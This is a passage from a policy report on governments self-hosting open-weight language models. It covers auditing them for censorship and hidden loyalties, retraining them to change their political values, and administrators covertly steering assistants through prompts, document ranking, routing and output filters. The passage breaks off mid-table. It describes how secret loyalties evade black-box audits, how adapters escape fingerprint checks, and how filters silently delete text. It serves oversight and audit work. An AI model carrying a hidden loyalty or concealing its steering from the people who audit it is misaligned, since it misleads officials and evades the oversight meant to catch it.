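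The company acknowledges that its test can't show whether anyone created the gap deliberately. A model might learn from ordinary text to associate certain kinds of client with certain kinds of code. Hirundo's follow-up gives this some support, because its repaired model still wrote less secure code for the American contractor than for the neutral client. Hirundo attributes the remaining effect to the type of organisation, not its country. For a ministry, the more practical finding may be that about a third of the programs written for the neutral client also leaked private data. Staff need to check the security of AI-written code whoever trained the model.

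Slanted summaries are harder to test for than security flaws in code, because an attack on a program either works or fails, while two honest people can disagree about whether a summary left out something important. A convincing test would need many documents, several careful readers who don't know which model wrote what, and a comparison with models from other countries. Until somebody runs such a test on the models and languages a government uses, the government can't be sure that its summaries are free of the original developer's influence. The evidence on political questions doesn't prove that the summaries are affected.

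### Secret loyalties

DeepSeek's censorship is easy to find because it is broad. Anyone who asks about Taiwan will see it, and thousands of users did within days. A secret loyalty, a hidden tendency to favour a particular person or group, can be less obvious. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that questioning a model from outside often misses such a loyalty, and that inspecting the model's training data works better.

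That study used research models, so it is not evidence that any published model has a secret loyalty. But the result is awkward for governments that self-host, because without the training data they can use only the less effective way of looking for one.

A government's response should depend on how likely it thinks a hidden loyalty is. A developer that hid one in a published model would risk ruining its reputation, because anyone can study the file for years afterwards. That risk may deter a company more than it would deter a state that had pressured the company or one of its employees. Proprietary models could also contain hidden loyalties, and their customers can inspect neither the data nor the weights.

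### What a government can check

Holding the weights makes some checks possible. An administration can ask its copy as many questions as it likes, in its own language and about its own politics, without revealing its concerns to the developer. It can also run two models side by side with the settings held fixed.

Questioning a model can't rule out a rare slant. If an administration asks 1,000 questions and finds no slanted answer, it can be 95 per cent confident only that the true rate is below about 0.3 per cent. A model that slants 0.3 per cent of its answers would pass that test about one time in twenty, since 0.997 to the power of 1,000 is roughly 0.05. If a million officials each asked one such question a day, that rate would produce 3,000 slanted answers daily. The calculation also holds only for questions like those in the test, so a government can't rely on it if the slant appears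 only in unusual circumstances.

Specialists with the weights can also study what happens inside a model. *Auditing AI Bias* (Rager and Bau, 2025) showed within days of R1's release that the model could produce a detailed account of the 1989 Tiananmen protests that it normally withheld. The knowledge was therefore in the weights, although the paper doesn't show how R1 came to withhold it. The method also produced lists of subjects R1 appeared to avoid, though Rager and Bau cautioned that they didn't fully understand how those lists related to its behaviour. Such methods help auditors who already suspect that a model is withholding information, but they are much less suited to certifying that it withholds nothing.

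Without the training data, the government can't find out which newspapers the developer left out or whether somebody added unusual material. When it does find a slant, it often won't be able to tell whether the cause was a deliberate instruction, a legal requirement or an unbalanced collection of text. A deliberate slant on one subject is a reason to distrust the developer on others, while an accidental one may only need correcting.

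A fully open model lets outsiders answer many of these questions. They can search the text for a politician's name, count how often documents support or oppose a policy, and read the examples used in post-training. Ceron and colleagues could do their study only because the developers of the three models they examined had published the pre-training text. Only one of the three, OLMo 3, also came with post-training data they could use. For Apertus, the public can see which opt-outs the Swiss team respected and how it scored the answers.

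Checking the published training data still takes a lot of work. The main training collection for OLMo 3 fills about four terabytes, and Ceron and colleagues analysed a sample of some 474,000 documents from it. That is enough to estimate a general lean to the left or right, but a search for something rare has to cover the whole collection. The government also has to trust that the published data is what the developer used. It could prove this completely only by repeating the training and comparing the results, which few states would pay for.

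A single ministry is unlikely to study much of a model's training data itself, but when that data is open, universities, rival developers and other governments can examine it and publish what they find. A ministry that downloads R1 also benefits from what researchers have learned about the model's answers, but those researchers can't trace the answers back to the training data.

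## Retraining a model to replace its developer's values

A government that dislikes its self-hosted model's answers can retrain it, and a few hundred examples are often enough to change how a model writes about politics. It is much harder to tell whether the training removed the developer's influence or only hid it, and whether it changed anything else.

### From a written standard to new weights

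Suppose the housing ministry finds that its assistant argues for rent subsidies whenever an official mentions them, and wants it to set out both sides. The team running the assistant would first write a document describing the behaviour it wants. "Be neutral" is too vague to train on, so the team has to decide whether both sides get equal space when the evidence favours one, and what the assistant should do when an official openly asks for a one-sided speech. The Swiss AI Charter behind Apertus is a document of this kind. Thomson Reuters–Imperial, a joint laboratory of the information company and Imperial College London, published another in August 2026. It draws on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, specifies that the model should be unbiased and impartial, and ranks safety and ethics above helpfulness.

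The team then collects real questions from officials and writes a good answer to each. This step involves many of the political choices. A charter can require balance without specifying whether "subsidies push up rents" is a finding or an opinion, so whoever writes the example answer has to decide. Teams often save time by having a stronger model draft the answers, which can introduce that model's views.

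Supervised fine-tuning comes next, as in the French tax administration's work on Llama 2. The training software checks how probable the model considers each token of the example answer, then adjusts the weights to reduce a number called the loss:

L(θ) = −Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁; θ)

Here x is the question, with any standing instructions, and yₜ is token number t of the example answer. θ is the full set of weights, and P is the probability that a model with those weights gives to the token after reading the question and the earlier tokens. Σₜ sums over every token in the answer, and log is the natural logarithm. A token given a probability of 90 per cent adds only about 0.1 to the loss, while one given 1 per cent adds 4.6. Training therefore pushes the weights most strongly where the model would have written something else.

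This teaches the model what to write, but not what to avoid. For that, the team can collect pairs of answers to the same question and mark the better one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on such pairs. As Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, explains, it pursues the same goal as older reinforcement learning methods without needing a separate model to score the answers. Its loss for one pair is:

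L(θ) = −log σ( β [ log( P(a | x; θ) / P(a | x; θ₀) ) − log( P(b | x; θ) / P(b | x; θ₀) ) ] )

The preferred answer is a and the rejected one is b. The weights θ₀ are a frozen copy from before this stage, so each fraction measures how much more or less probable an answer has become since then. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The team chooses the positive number β, and a larger value keeps the model closer to the frozen copy.

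At the start, the two sets of weights are identical, so both fractions equal 1, their logarithms are 0, and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.693. With β at 0.1, if training doubles the probability of the good answer and halves that of the bad one, the loss falls to about 0.626. Training continues to lower the loss over thousands of pairs.

Finally, the team tests the new model on questions that weren't in its training data. Besides rent subsidies, these should cover ordinary office work, other political subjects and dangerous requests that the model ought to refuse. The team also has to keep the old weights so that it can compare the new model with the original.

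### What an adapter saves

Retraining every weight in a large model takes many chips because the software has to store several extra numbers per weight during training. Many teams instead use low-rank adapters, which leave the original weights unchanged and train a small correction to them.

Llama 3.1 8B represents text internally as lists of 4,096 numbers. A matrix that turns one such list into another has 4,096 × 4,096 weights, or about 16.8 million. An adapter builds its correction to this matrix by multiplying two thin matrices, one of 4,096 × 16 and one of 16 × 4,096. Together these contain 131,072 numbers, 0.8 per cent of the full matrix. The adapter's rank, here 16, limits the correction to 16 independent directions, which is usually enough to change a model's tone or opinions.

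Because an adapter takes fewer resources to train than the full model, a small team can do the retraining. Adapters also make changes easier to hide, because an adapter can be stored in a separate small file that the administrator loads alongside the model and can later remove. An auditor who checked only the fingerprint of the main weights file would find no change.

### R1 1776

Perplexity, an American AI search company, retrained the full 671-billion-weight DeepSeek R1 to try to remove its developer's censorship. It announced the result, R1 1776, on 18 February 2025 (TestingCatalog, *Perplexity AI unlocks R1 1776 for developers with open source release*).

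Human experts listed about 300 topics that the Chinese Communist Party censors, and Perplexity built a classifier to recognise questions about them in several languages. It used the classifier to select 40,000 prompts from users who had agreed to let the company train on them, excluding any with personal information, according to Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship*. Good answers were harder to find than prompts. According to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*, the company had not disclosed its exact sources for the answers, so outsiders can't check what replaced the official Chinese positions.

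On the download page for R1 1776, Perplexity describes a test set of over 1,000 examples, which human annotators and language models used to look for evasive answers. The company also reports that the retrained model did as well as R1 in mathematics and reasoning. Naseh and colleagues put their 10,030 censored questions to R1 1776 and found none of R1's censorship patterns. But GPT-4.1 rated only about 42 per cent of its answers factually accurate, and OpenAI's o3 rated 37.5 per cent accurate. Both judges make mistakes, but the low scores suggest that a model can stop avoiding a subject and still answer questions about it inaccurately.

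Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, found a stranger problem in a smaller version of R1 1776, with 70 billion weights. They wrote the opening words of the model's reply, such as "I remember the full list of forbidden topics", and let the model continue, rather than relying on a fixed list of questions. For each topic it named, they had it write six requests and checked whether it would answer them. If it refused at least half, they counted the topic as forbidden and used it to search for more. In an earlier test on a model whose 36 trained refusal topics are public, the method found more than 80 per cent of them.

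The search results for R1 1776 depended on how precisely its weights were stored. Quantisation rounds the weights to save memory, so an office can run a large model on fewer chips. The model refused ten groups of politically sensitive topics with 8-bit weights, but none of them with the original 16-bit weights. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company had tested the 16-bit version during development but was running the quantised version for its customers. Perplexity had fixed this by 8 April 2025.

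*The “uncensored” Perplexity-R1-1776 becomes censored again after quantizing*, an online post about the finding, suggests that compression could have rounded away the changes made in retraining. Suppose retraining moved a weight from 0.500 to 0.503, and compression rounds weights to the nearest 0.01. The weight would return to 0.50. If most of the changes were this small, compression would leave DeepSeek's version. The post presents this as a guess, though it fits the result well.

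Rager and colleagues also found censorship in DeepSeek's own 70-billion-parameter model, which was trained on R1's answers, whereas Naseh and colleagues had found almost none in such models. The two groups used different questions and methods, and a method that searches for refusals will find more of them than a fixed list of questions. Perplexity's test set was also a fixed list. A ministry short of chips will probably compress its model, so it needs to test the compressed version. It also needs to include some questions that the retraining team didn't choose.

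### Editing the weights directly

Some researchers remove refusals by editing a model's weights directly instead of retraining it. They compare the model's internal activations when it refuses with those when it answers, find the direction in which the two sets differ, and change the weights so that the model can no longer produce activations in that direction. Volunteers publish many "uncensored" models made this way.

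A model that no longer refuses may still give answers that reflect the developer's opinions. Ko (2026), in *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased*, compared two models with their uncensored versions on questions about Taiwan. Uncensoring the models mostly left their positions unchanged, and had less effect than whether the question used the Chinese characters common in Taiwan or those of the mainland. Ko is a member of Taiwan's parliament and has a political interest in the subject, but the finding isn't limited to Chinese developers, since one of the two models came from NVIDIA.

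Thomson Reuters used a more careful version of this editing on a much larger model. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report by Chen, Parker and colleagues, describes how the company turned Alibaba's Qwen3.5, with 397 billion weights, into a model for lawyers, tax advisers and journalists. The researchers replaced the model's values before teaching it any law. They found the direction that separates value-laden answers from neutral ones and removed it from the weights, while protecting the parts that matter most for other skills. They then used DPO to train the model towards the constitution mentioned above. They called the result Snowdon and trained it further on professional work to produce Thomson.

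| Score, per cent | Qwen3.5 | Snowdon | Thomson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political neutrality | 51.5 | 85.3 | 97.3 |
| Robustness | 66.7 | 42.2 | 60.3 |
| Adversarial safety testing | 95.9 | 78.8 | 93.4 |
| Average of all tests except adversarial testing | 73.0 | 73.6 | 78.5 |

Replacing the values greatly improved neutrality and barely changed general ability, but the other two safety scores fell sharply. Later training recovered most of that loss. Cruder edits do more damage. According to FriendliAI's description of the smaller Snowdon model, a plain edit cut the model's refusals of unsafe requests from 98.5 to 73.2 per cent, while the laboratory's version refused 97.8 per cent. A ministry that copied a simple method from the internet could easily end up with an assistant that is politically balanced but more likely to help with a crime.

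The final training run for the large Thomson model cost less than $450,000. The whole programme, including staff, experiments and work the company can reuse, cost about $40 million. DINUM's AI budget could have paid for the final run but not for the research Thomson Reuters used to design it. A government that adopts published methods can skip some of that research, though it would still need people who can tell when a result looks wrong.

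In Imperial College London's *Imperial and Thomson Reuters pioneer technical approach that could broaden access*, project leader Jonathan Richard Schwarz presents this as an affordable alternative to training a sovereign model from scratch. *Project Greenhouse* (2026), which describes an attempt to build a fully open search system, does not count Thomson as fully open or sovereign because details of how Alibaba made Qwen are unavailable. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they had no control over the data Alibaba used. Their tests show that Thomson Reuters now decides how the model handles the political questions in them, but Alibaba's choices may still shape its answers on untested subjects.

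### Whether the old preference goes away

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, studied which kinds of training can remove a preference a model already has. They used American survey questions on which the majorities of two groups gave different answers, including 200 that divided Democrats from Republicans. They reworded each training question in 25 ways and built 11 training sets, in which one party's share of the answers rose from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 10.

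The researchers used supervised fine-tuning on these mixtures to produce 11 versions of Llama 3.1 8B with different leanings. They scored each version by dividing the number of answers that matched the Democratic majority's by the number that matched either party's majority. The scores ranged from 0.00 to 0.99, where 0.5 means an even split. They then retrained each version, using different methods and all 11 mixtures, to see what it would take to bring the score back to 0.5.

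A second round of supervised fine-tuning always worked, as long as each party supplied between 40 and 60 per cent of the new examples. DPO was much less effective. On a balanced set, it left the models close to where they had started, and it brought an extreme model to an even split only when a clear majority of the new examples took the opposing side.

The two formulas help to explain this. In supervised fine-tuning, an answer to which the model assigns a low probability produces a large loss, so balanced examples move a one-sided model towards the middle. DPO measures only the model's change from the frozen copy, which has the same slant that the training is meant to correct. At the start, every pair therefore has equal weight regardless of the model's slant, and balanced pairs cancel each other out. A ministry that used DPO on a balanced set of examples might therefore preserve the developer's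 slant almost exactly.

Liu and colleagues also tried group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model writes several answers and training reinforces those that score better than the others. Some sequences that included GRPO could not restore balance with any mixture. The researchers suggest that when a model nearly always picks the same option, its answers all score alike, so GRPO has few differences in score to train on.

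Supervised fine-tuning exaggerates any imbalance in its training examples. A model trained on examples that were 70 per cent Democratic sided with Democrats more than 70 per cent of the time on subjects that the training covered. The effect was weaker when the model reasoned before answering. A team that tries to balance its examples but leaves a slight tilt will therefore get a model with a larger tilt.

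Even a model with the right score may lose it when it is given new instructions or its latest training is partly undone. The researchers told their models to ignore earlier instructions and give the other party's answer. Among models trained in two rounds, this flipped 2 per cent of the relevant answers in those trained to agree with Republicans both times, 14 per cent in those trained to agree with Democrats both times, and 58 per cent in those that had been neutral throughout. The researchers also scaled back the weight changes from the last round. This hardly affected models whose party preference had stayed the same, but it flipped 59 per cent of answers in models that had switched from Republican to Democratic and 48 per cent in those that had switched the other way.

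These results come from a small model's multiple-choice answers, and the researchers had installed the preferences shortly before trying to remove them. A developer's preferences come from far more training and could be harder to shift. The experiment still gives a government reason for caution, because a neutral model is easier to sway with a prompt than a partisan one, and retraining can also restore a model's earlier preferences.

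Tam examined the internal activations of Llama 3.1 8B to find out what the model's neutrality consists of. The model comes in a base version and a version that Meta post-trained as an assistant. Earlier research had used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to find a direction in the assistant's activations that separates Republican text from Democratic text. Tam gave both versions 84 sentence openings, such as "Medicare for All would", and measured where each opening fell along that direction.

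The base model's scores spanned 1.75, and the assistant's only 0.40. The base model often completed political sentences as an advocate would, while the assistant described the policy or listed several views. Tam then pushed the models' internal numbers towards particular kinds of partisan speech, such as attacks on President Biden. The base model's text became partisan, but the assistant's stayed balanced. Meta's training had apparently preserved the model's knowledge of partisanship but stopped it from affecting what the model wrote. But when earlier researchers pushed the assistant along the whole partisan direction, it did produce partisan text.

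Tam calls this neutrality a mask. That may be a little harsh, since the assistant stayed neutral through several deliberate attempts to change that, and a model with no representation of how Republicans and Democrats talk would be useless for summarising a debate. The study also covers only one small model, and the base model's scores are harder to interpret because the direction came from the assistant. But Meta had far more examples than a ministry could collect. If its training left the partisan structure intact, a ministry's probably would too.

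This may not matter for everyday work, because officials see only what the model writes. It does matter when somebody compresses the model, retrains it for another purpose or tries to talk it out of its neutrality. A hidden loyalty is worse, since a team can't collect examples to correct a tendency it hasn't found.

### Changes that spread to other subjects

Retraining can also change more than intended. In *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four models with 3 to 8 billion weights on right-leaning answers about a single subject, such as crime or immigration. The models moved to the right on other subjects as well.

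To find out why, the researchers trained left-leaning and right-leaning versions of each model and looked for the internal units, or neurons, that behaved most differently. About 4 per cent of the neurons were involved in political opinions on every subject, and fewer than 1 per cent in opinions on just one. Copying the activity of the general neurons from a right-leaning model into an unaltered one shifted its answers on all subjects. When the researchers froze those neurons during training, the spread to other subjects did not stop, but it fell by an average of 20 per cent on their measure. In Llama 3.1 8B, it fell by about half after training on crime but by less than a tenth after training on science.

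The training examples needn't even be political. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on sets of 50 to 200 questions and answers, most of them factually defensible, that all passed OpenAI's moderation checks. Training on one set, which gave dry, academic answers about economics from a free-market perspective, moved the model to the right on subjects such as criminal justice and the environment, by an average of 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1. Training GPT-4.1 on left-leaning answers to the same economic questions moved it 0.17 to the left.

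Training on 50 answers about hiring, performance reviews and workplace conflict moved the model to the left by 0.15 on unrelated subjects, nearly as far as the openly left-leaning economics set did. The answers read like the work of a personnel consultant and tended to explain individual problems as effects of the system. This is the result most relevant to a civil service, because any ministry might train its assistant on its own personnel guidance without suspecting that this could affect what the assistant writes about policing.

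The trained models also gave more extreme answers to leading questions. One free-market model endorsed claims about race and intelligence that the original model dismissed, and a left-leaning one argued that redistributing power usually takes violence or the threat of it. Ordinary tests would not have revealed this, because nearly all the models did as well in mathematics as before.

Graham and colleagues tried diluting the economics examples with an equal number of general ones. The right-leaning model then differed significantly from the original on only two of ten subjects, but the left-leaning one still differed on all ten and kept about half of its shift. Even their "balanced" economics answers moved the model slightly to the right. A simpler precaution is to paste five of the examples into a prompt and see how the original model's answers change. This usually shows which way training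 would shift the model, but understates how far.

### Training for consistency

One way to reduce slant is to reward a model for treating opposing sides alike, without telling it what to think of either. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test built from 50 pairs of matching subjects, such as socialism and capitalism, or Obama and Reagan. The model argues for and against each subject. A language model judge then compares the two answers for differences in framing, such as caveats that appear on one side only. A separate score measures how helpful the answers are, because a model could otherwise look fair by refusing everything.

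The training uses the same idea. For each subject, the researchers had a language model write one left-leaning and one right-leaning answer. The judge rates where each new answer falls between the two on a scale from 1 to 5, and the reward is highest at 3, the midpoint. On these questions, training multiplies that reward by a helpfulness score, so an evasive answer gets a low reward even if it is balanced.

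Phan and colleagues trained Alibaba's Qwen3-14B this way, using adapters and only about 1,000 prompts. Its score for consistent framing rose from 20.9 to 61.5 per cent, and its helpfulness score from 51.6 to 95.1 per cent. Grok 4.1 Fast, the best of the leading models they tested, scored 47.4 and 87.6 per cent. Qwen's score also rose from 82 to 98 per cent on another group's test of whether a model helps equally with opposing political requests.

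This is the best evidence so far that a small team can make a model visibly fairer than its developer did. The researchers trained with one judge, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and measured the results with another, GPT-5.5, so the model hadn't just learned one judge's preferences. But the training depends heavily on the two sample answers for each subject. If the left-leaning answer is mild and the right-leaning one is extreme, the midpoint will be well to the right, and the model will learn to treat that as balance. Both sample answers came from an American company's model, so a government that copied the method would import another developer's idea of the political centre.

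The subjects were also mainly American. Phan and colleagues expect the method to work for countries with several parties, but somebody would have to choose new subjects and decide which answers mark the ends of the scale. They tested only single questions, so a model could still drift towards an official's opinions over a long conversation.

### From small models to large ones

Most of these experiments used models with 3 to 14 billion weights, much smaller than the best open models a government could host. But visible behaviour seems to change just as readily in large models. Perplexity retrained a model with 671 billion weights, and Thomson Reuters raised the neutrality score of its 397-billion-weight model by more than that of its 35-billion-weight model, though the smaller model started with a higher score.

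Unintended shifts may be worse in larger models. When Graham and colleagues repeated their economics experiment on Google's Gemma 3, which has 12 billion weights, the average shift was 0.04 to the right or 0.09 to the left, well below the figures for GPT-4.1. Size may not be the reason, since the two models come from different companies and the researchers trained them with different software. But a ministry shouldn't assume that training a larger model on housing will affect only its answers about housing.

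Much less is known about how deeply retraining changes a model's values. The findings of Liu and colleagues on stability and Tam's on hidden partisan structure both come from Llama 3.1 8B, and Tam's methods needed a supercomputer even at that size. The compression problem appeared at 70 billion weights, so the fragility isn't limited to very small models. Until someone repeats the stability tests on models with hundreds of billions of weights, a government that retrains one should treat the result as a change in behaviour that may not last. It can check whether the change lasts fairly cheaply by compressing the model, arguing with it and retraining a copy on something harmless, and repeating the political questions after each test.

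### The same method for a partisan assistant

Every technique described here works equally well in reverse. In the DPO formula, swapping a and b trains the model towards the answers it was supposed to avoid. In consistency training, moving the highest reward from 3 to 1 or 5 would produce a model that always leaned one way while still sounding helpful. The work would cost the same and need no extra skill.

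An administration that holds the weights can therefore replace much of the developer's influence, but only with its own. The housing ministry's team could retrain the model to remove a slant in favour of rent subsidies, and a later team could add a slant against them. Neither team would need the developer's permission, and officials would at most notice that the answers had changed.

The obvious safeguard is to inspect the training examples, which would catch a crude attempt but might miss a subtle one. Graham and colleagues' personnel answers contained nothing that a reviewer would have stopped. Liu and colleagues went further and trained models on partisan models' answers to 5,000 questions from each of three standard test sets, one of them consisting of school mathematics problems. The newly trained models picked up some of the partisan models' political preferences every time, although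 none of the questions had asked for an opinion.

An auditor would be more likely to catch this by asking the model the same political questions before and after each round of training, including questions on subjects the training didn't cover. The auditor would need both sets of weights, and in a self-hosted system the administrator may be the only one who has them.

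## How administrators can steer an assistant without retraining it

An auditor could find every weight in a ministry's model unchanged after a year of use, even though the assistant now gives officials quite different answers. Retraining takes skill and chips, and it either alters the fingerprint of the weights or leaves an adapter file behind. The layers around the model are easier to change, and users can't see most of them.

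### Eight controls and the traces they leave

Besides the system prompt and the document collection, an administrator controls how the software ranks documents, which matters because the model reads only the few at the top. The administrator also sets the routing, which decides which of several models answers a request. Practice varies, but where one central team runs a self-hosted assistant, the position is roughly this:

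| Control | Who can change it | How fast | What users would notice | What record remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The central team | Minutes | Perhaps a new tone, but not the text | Old versions, if the team saves them |
| Document collection | The team, or the office that supplies the documents | Minutes to remove one, longer to add many | A missing document, if they already knew of it | Backups and deletion records |
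| Ranking of sources | The team's engineers | Hours or days, with testing | Very little, because the cited sources are real | A change in the code or settings |
| Default model and routing | The team | Minutes, if both models are running | A different style or more mistakes | Settings, and the model's name in the log |
| Output filters | The team | Minutes for a list of words, days for a trained classifier | A refusal, but not a deleted sentence | The original answer, if the filter stores it |
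| Tools | The team and the owner of the connected database | Minutes to remove, weeks to connect | A missing function | Access records in both systems |
| User permissions | Account managers in each ministry | Minutes | Documents they can no longer open | Account records |
| Access to logs | The team | Minutes | Nothing | A second log of who read the first, if there is one |

The last column depends largely on whether the team habitually saves each change with its date, author and reason, as programmers do with code, or hurriedly types over the old text. Either way, the people who make the changes usually also keep any record of them.

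### A few words in the system prompt

*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) reports that when academic audits gave AI models political questionnaires, the answers depended more on the prompt than on the model. A government that tests a model's politics before installing it has therefore tested only part of what will shape its answers.

Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, measured how much a short label can shift a model's political answers. They had seven open-weight models, with 7 to 72 billion weights, respond to the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test while playing 200,000 invented people. The test places answers on an economic and a social axis, each running from −10 to 10. The researchers then added "right-authoritarian" or "left-libertarian" to each person's description and repeated the test.

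The first label moved the three largest models about 5 points to the right on economics and 7 points towards authority. The second moved them only about 1 to 2 points in the intended direction, perhaps because they already leaned that way. It even moved three of the four smaller models to the right on economics. These tests used role-playing prompts with fixed answer choices, so they show how far a model's answers can move. One line in a ministry's prompt would probably change a briefing less.

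The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes a test of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. The newspaper asked Grok 41 political questions under the successive system prompts that xAI had used. By 11 July 2025, the answers to more than half had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. A version for businesses, which ran without these prompts, gave much more neutral answers.

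The prompts had imprecise effects, though. About a third of the answers, mostly on social issues, had moved to the left, according to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). An instruction to be "politically incorrect" led Grok to praise Hitler, and xAI had to withdraw it for a time. An administrator who wants a reliable slant on one policy would have to test the wording carefully, but that is still far less work than retraining.

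Administrators can change an assistant's answers quickly by editing its prompt. After Grok named misinformation and disinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, its owner, Elon Musk, said he would "fix that by morning", and the answer changed to low fertility rates, according to WUSF (2025), an American public radio station. Employees can make such changes too. In May 2025 a single xAI employee added a passage about "white genocide" in South Africa to the prompt, and Grok repeated the claim in public until the company removed the passage. In France, DINUM, a service of the prime minister, controls the equivalent text.

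Administrators can also shift answers without meaning to. Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025), in *Position is Power*, told six commercial models which of 50 demographic groups their reader belonged to, placing the information either in the system prompt or in the user's message. All six models described people with more bias when the information was in the system prompt, and the difference was greater in larger models. The placement could also change how models ranked groups for scarce resources. A harmless-looking line telling a benefits assistant that most of its readers are recent immigrants might therefore affect how it describes or ranks people, as well as its vocabulary.

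Users can't reliably check an assistant's instructions by asking it about them. Neumann and colleagues quote a prompt that Microsoft suggested to customers of its Azure OpenAI service. The prompt tells the model to decline such questions because its rules are "confidential and permanent".

### Choosing the documents and their order

Administrators can shift an assistant's answers by selecting the documents it uses, without giving it any political instruction. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Factual Yet One-Sided*, tested this with 210 questions on 42 disputed topics. They made two versions of a collection of more than 50,000 documents, adding true but one-sided documents that were all in favour in one version and all against in the other. Two people checked 252 of the 588 added documents and judged that each contained verifiable claims supported by its sources.

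For each question, the software gave the five best-matching documents to Claude Opus 4.8. Another model scored the answer as +1 if it supported the proposal, 0 if it was neutral and −1 if it opposed it. With two documents added to each topic, an average of 6.4 per cent of its debate material, the mean score was +0.12 in the favourable version and −0.13 in the unfavourable one. With seven added documents, or 18.9 per cent, the means were +0.37 and −0.33. Both versions used the same model, questions and instructions.

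Four open-weight models that a government could host moved the same way. At the highest concentration, their scores ranged from +0.32 to +0.50 in the favourable version and from −0.10 to −0.42 in the unfavourable one. The unfavourable documents shifted Google's Gemma 4 the least.

Yang and colleagues designed the experiment as an attack by an outsider who slips documents into a collection. An administrator can add documents directly and can also delete them, which the experiment didn't try. The researchers countered the added documents with a ranking rule that chose two supporting documents, two opposing ones and one neutral one from the 50 best matches. At the highest concentration, this cut the mean scores to +0.15 and +0.04, whereas telling the model to weigh both sides left them at +0.26 and −0.29. Deletion may be harder to repair, because a ranking rule can't choose a document that is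 no longer in the collection.

An administrator could also slant the answers by setting the same rule to choose only five documents that support one side. An auditor who listed the collection would still find both sides fully represented, and an official who opened the sources would find five genuine studies.

Even a balanced selection of sources doesn't guarantee a balanced answer. In *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?*, Lai, Zou and colleagues (2026) asked models 1,907 questions about news events, supplying three articles on each event, from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. They labelled some facts as slanted, meaning true but chosen or emphasised in a way that could sway a reader. Eight open-weight models, with up to 72 billion weights, repeated between 41 and 66 per cent of each side's slanted facts. Large models repeated more of them than small ones from the same family.

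Instructing the model to be neutral helped little. In one Qwen model, the instruction reduced slanted facts from 10 to 6.7 per cent of the answer, but coverage of ordinary facts also fell from 54 to 43 per cent. People agreed only moderately on which facts were slanted, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, both studies suggest that an honest administrator can't fix a poor choice of sources by adding a sentence about balance to the prompt.

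Document selection has less influence when the evidence is clear. *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases* (2025) found that the slant of the collection was the main cause of stereotyped answers in six models, but had much less effect when the question included enough information to determine the answer. A one-sided collection should therefore do more to distort an answer about whether rent subsidies work than one about when a claim expires, provided the collection still includes the rule that sets the date.

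### Models, filters and tools

In the first version of France's Assistant, officials could not choose the model. Région académique Île-de-France's *Charte d'usage de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026), a set of rules for education staff in the Paris region, mentions this choice as a possible later feature. Until it is added, everyone uses DINUM's default model. The charter also describes a project mode in which officials can add their own instructions and reference documents. This makes them somewhat less dependent on the central collection, although their instructions presumably still rank below DINUM's.

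Routing can be more selective than changing the default model. The software might send translations to a small model and legal questions to a large one, which saves money and does no harm if both are good enough. It could also send every question about one minister's policy to a retrained model. If the administrator had approved both models, each set of weights would still match its approved fingerprint, so the auditor would need the routing rules to detect this.

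An output filter acts on a reply after the model has written it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla used one in a study of hidden persuasion, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026). Their chatbot inserted arguments about universal basic income into its replies, and a second model judged whether each argument looked natural. If an argument in the closing paragraph looked forced, the software deleted the paragraph before the participant saw it. A ministry's filter could remove a warning about legal risk in the same way, and the official would see only a slightly shorter answer.

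Refusals are easier to see, but users may not know how widely they apply. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* cites a finding that Google's chatbot refused to answer 90 per cent of questions about Vladimir Putin asked in Russian and 19 per cent of those asked in English. Someone who used only English would have had little idea how often it refused in Russian.

Administrators can steer an assistant by changing which tools it can use, and this matters more as assistants begin to carry out whole tasks. An assistant that can search tribunal decisions may warn a caseworker that her department keeps losing a certain kind of case. If administrators disconnect that database, the warnings stop, and most people would accept a maintenance notice as the explanation. Changing permissions can have the same effect on just one person or office, so comparing results with colleagues can help reveal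 it.

Officials can look for changes in an assistant by asking it the same questions repeatedly. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) did this with five chatbot configurations, asking each to judge 40 presidential actions and 15 possible reforms every day for 30 days. The researchers had only an ordinary user's access, with no control over the model version, routing, system prompt or retrieval. A small group of civil servants could run a similar test on their own assistant. They would be able to detect that something had changed, but not which of these layers was responsible.

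### One disputed claim, four letters

In this invented example, Ms Brandt receives housing benefit. On 1 April the office cut it by €150 a month because it was counting her adult son's wages. She writes on 20 June that he moved out at the end of March. He rents a room without a written lease, so she encloses a letter from his landlord.

An official pastes in the letter and asks the assistant to draft a reply. The assistant finds the regulations, which restore the benefit from the date the household changed, and a guidance note that lets caseworkers accept a landlord's letter when no lease exists. It then writes a good reply.

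Suppose the administrator had made one of three changes the night before. The first adds a sentence to the system prompt: "Defend the department's decisions and do not suggest ways to challenge them." The second removes the guidance note from the collection. The third switches the default to a smaller, cheaper model that confuses the date of the move with the date of Ms Brandt's letter.

| Version | Proof that the son has left | Money for April to June | Right of appeal |
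|---|---|---|---|
| No change | Accepts the landlord's letter | €450 | Explains how to appeal |
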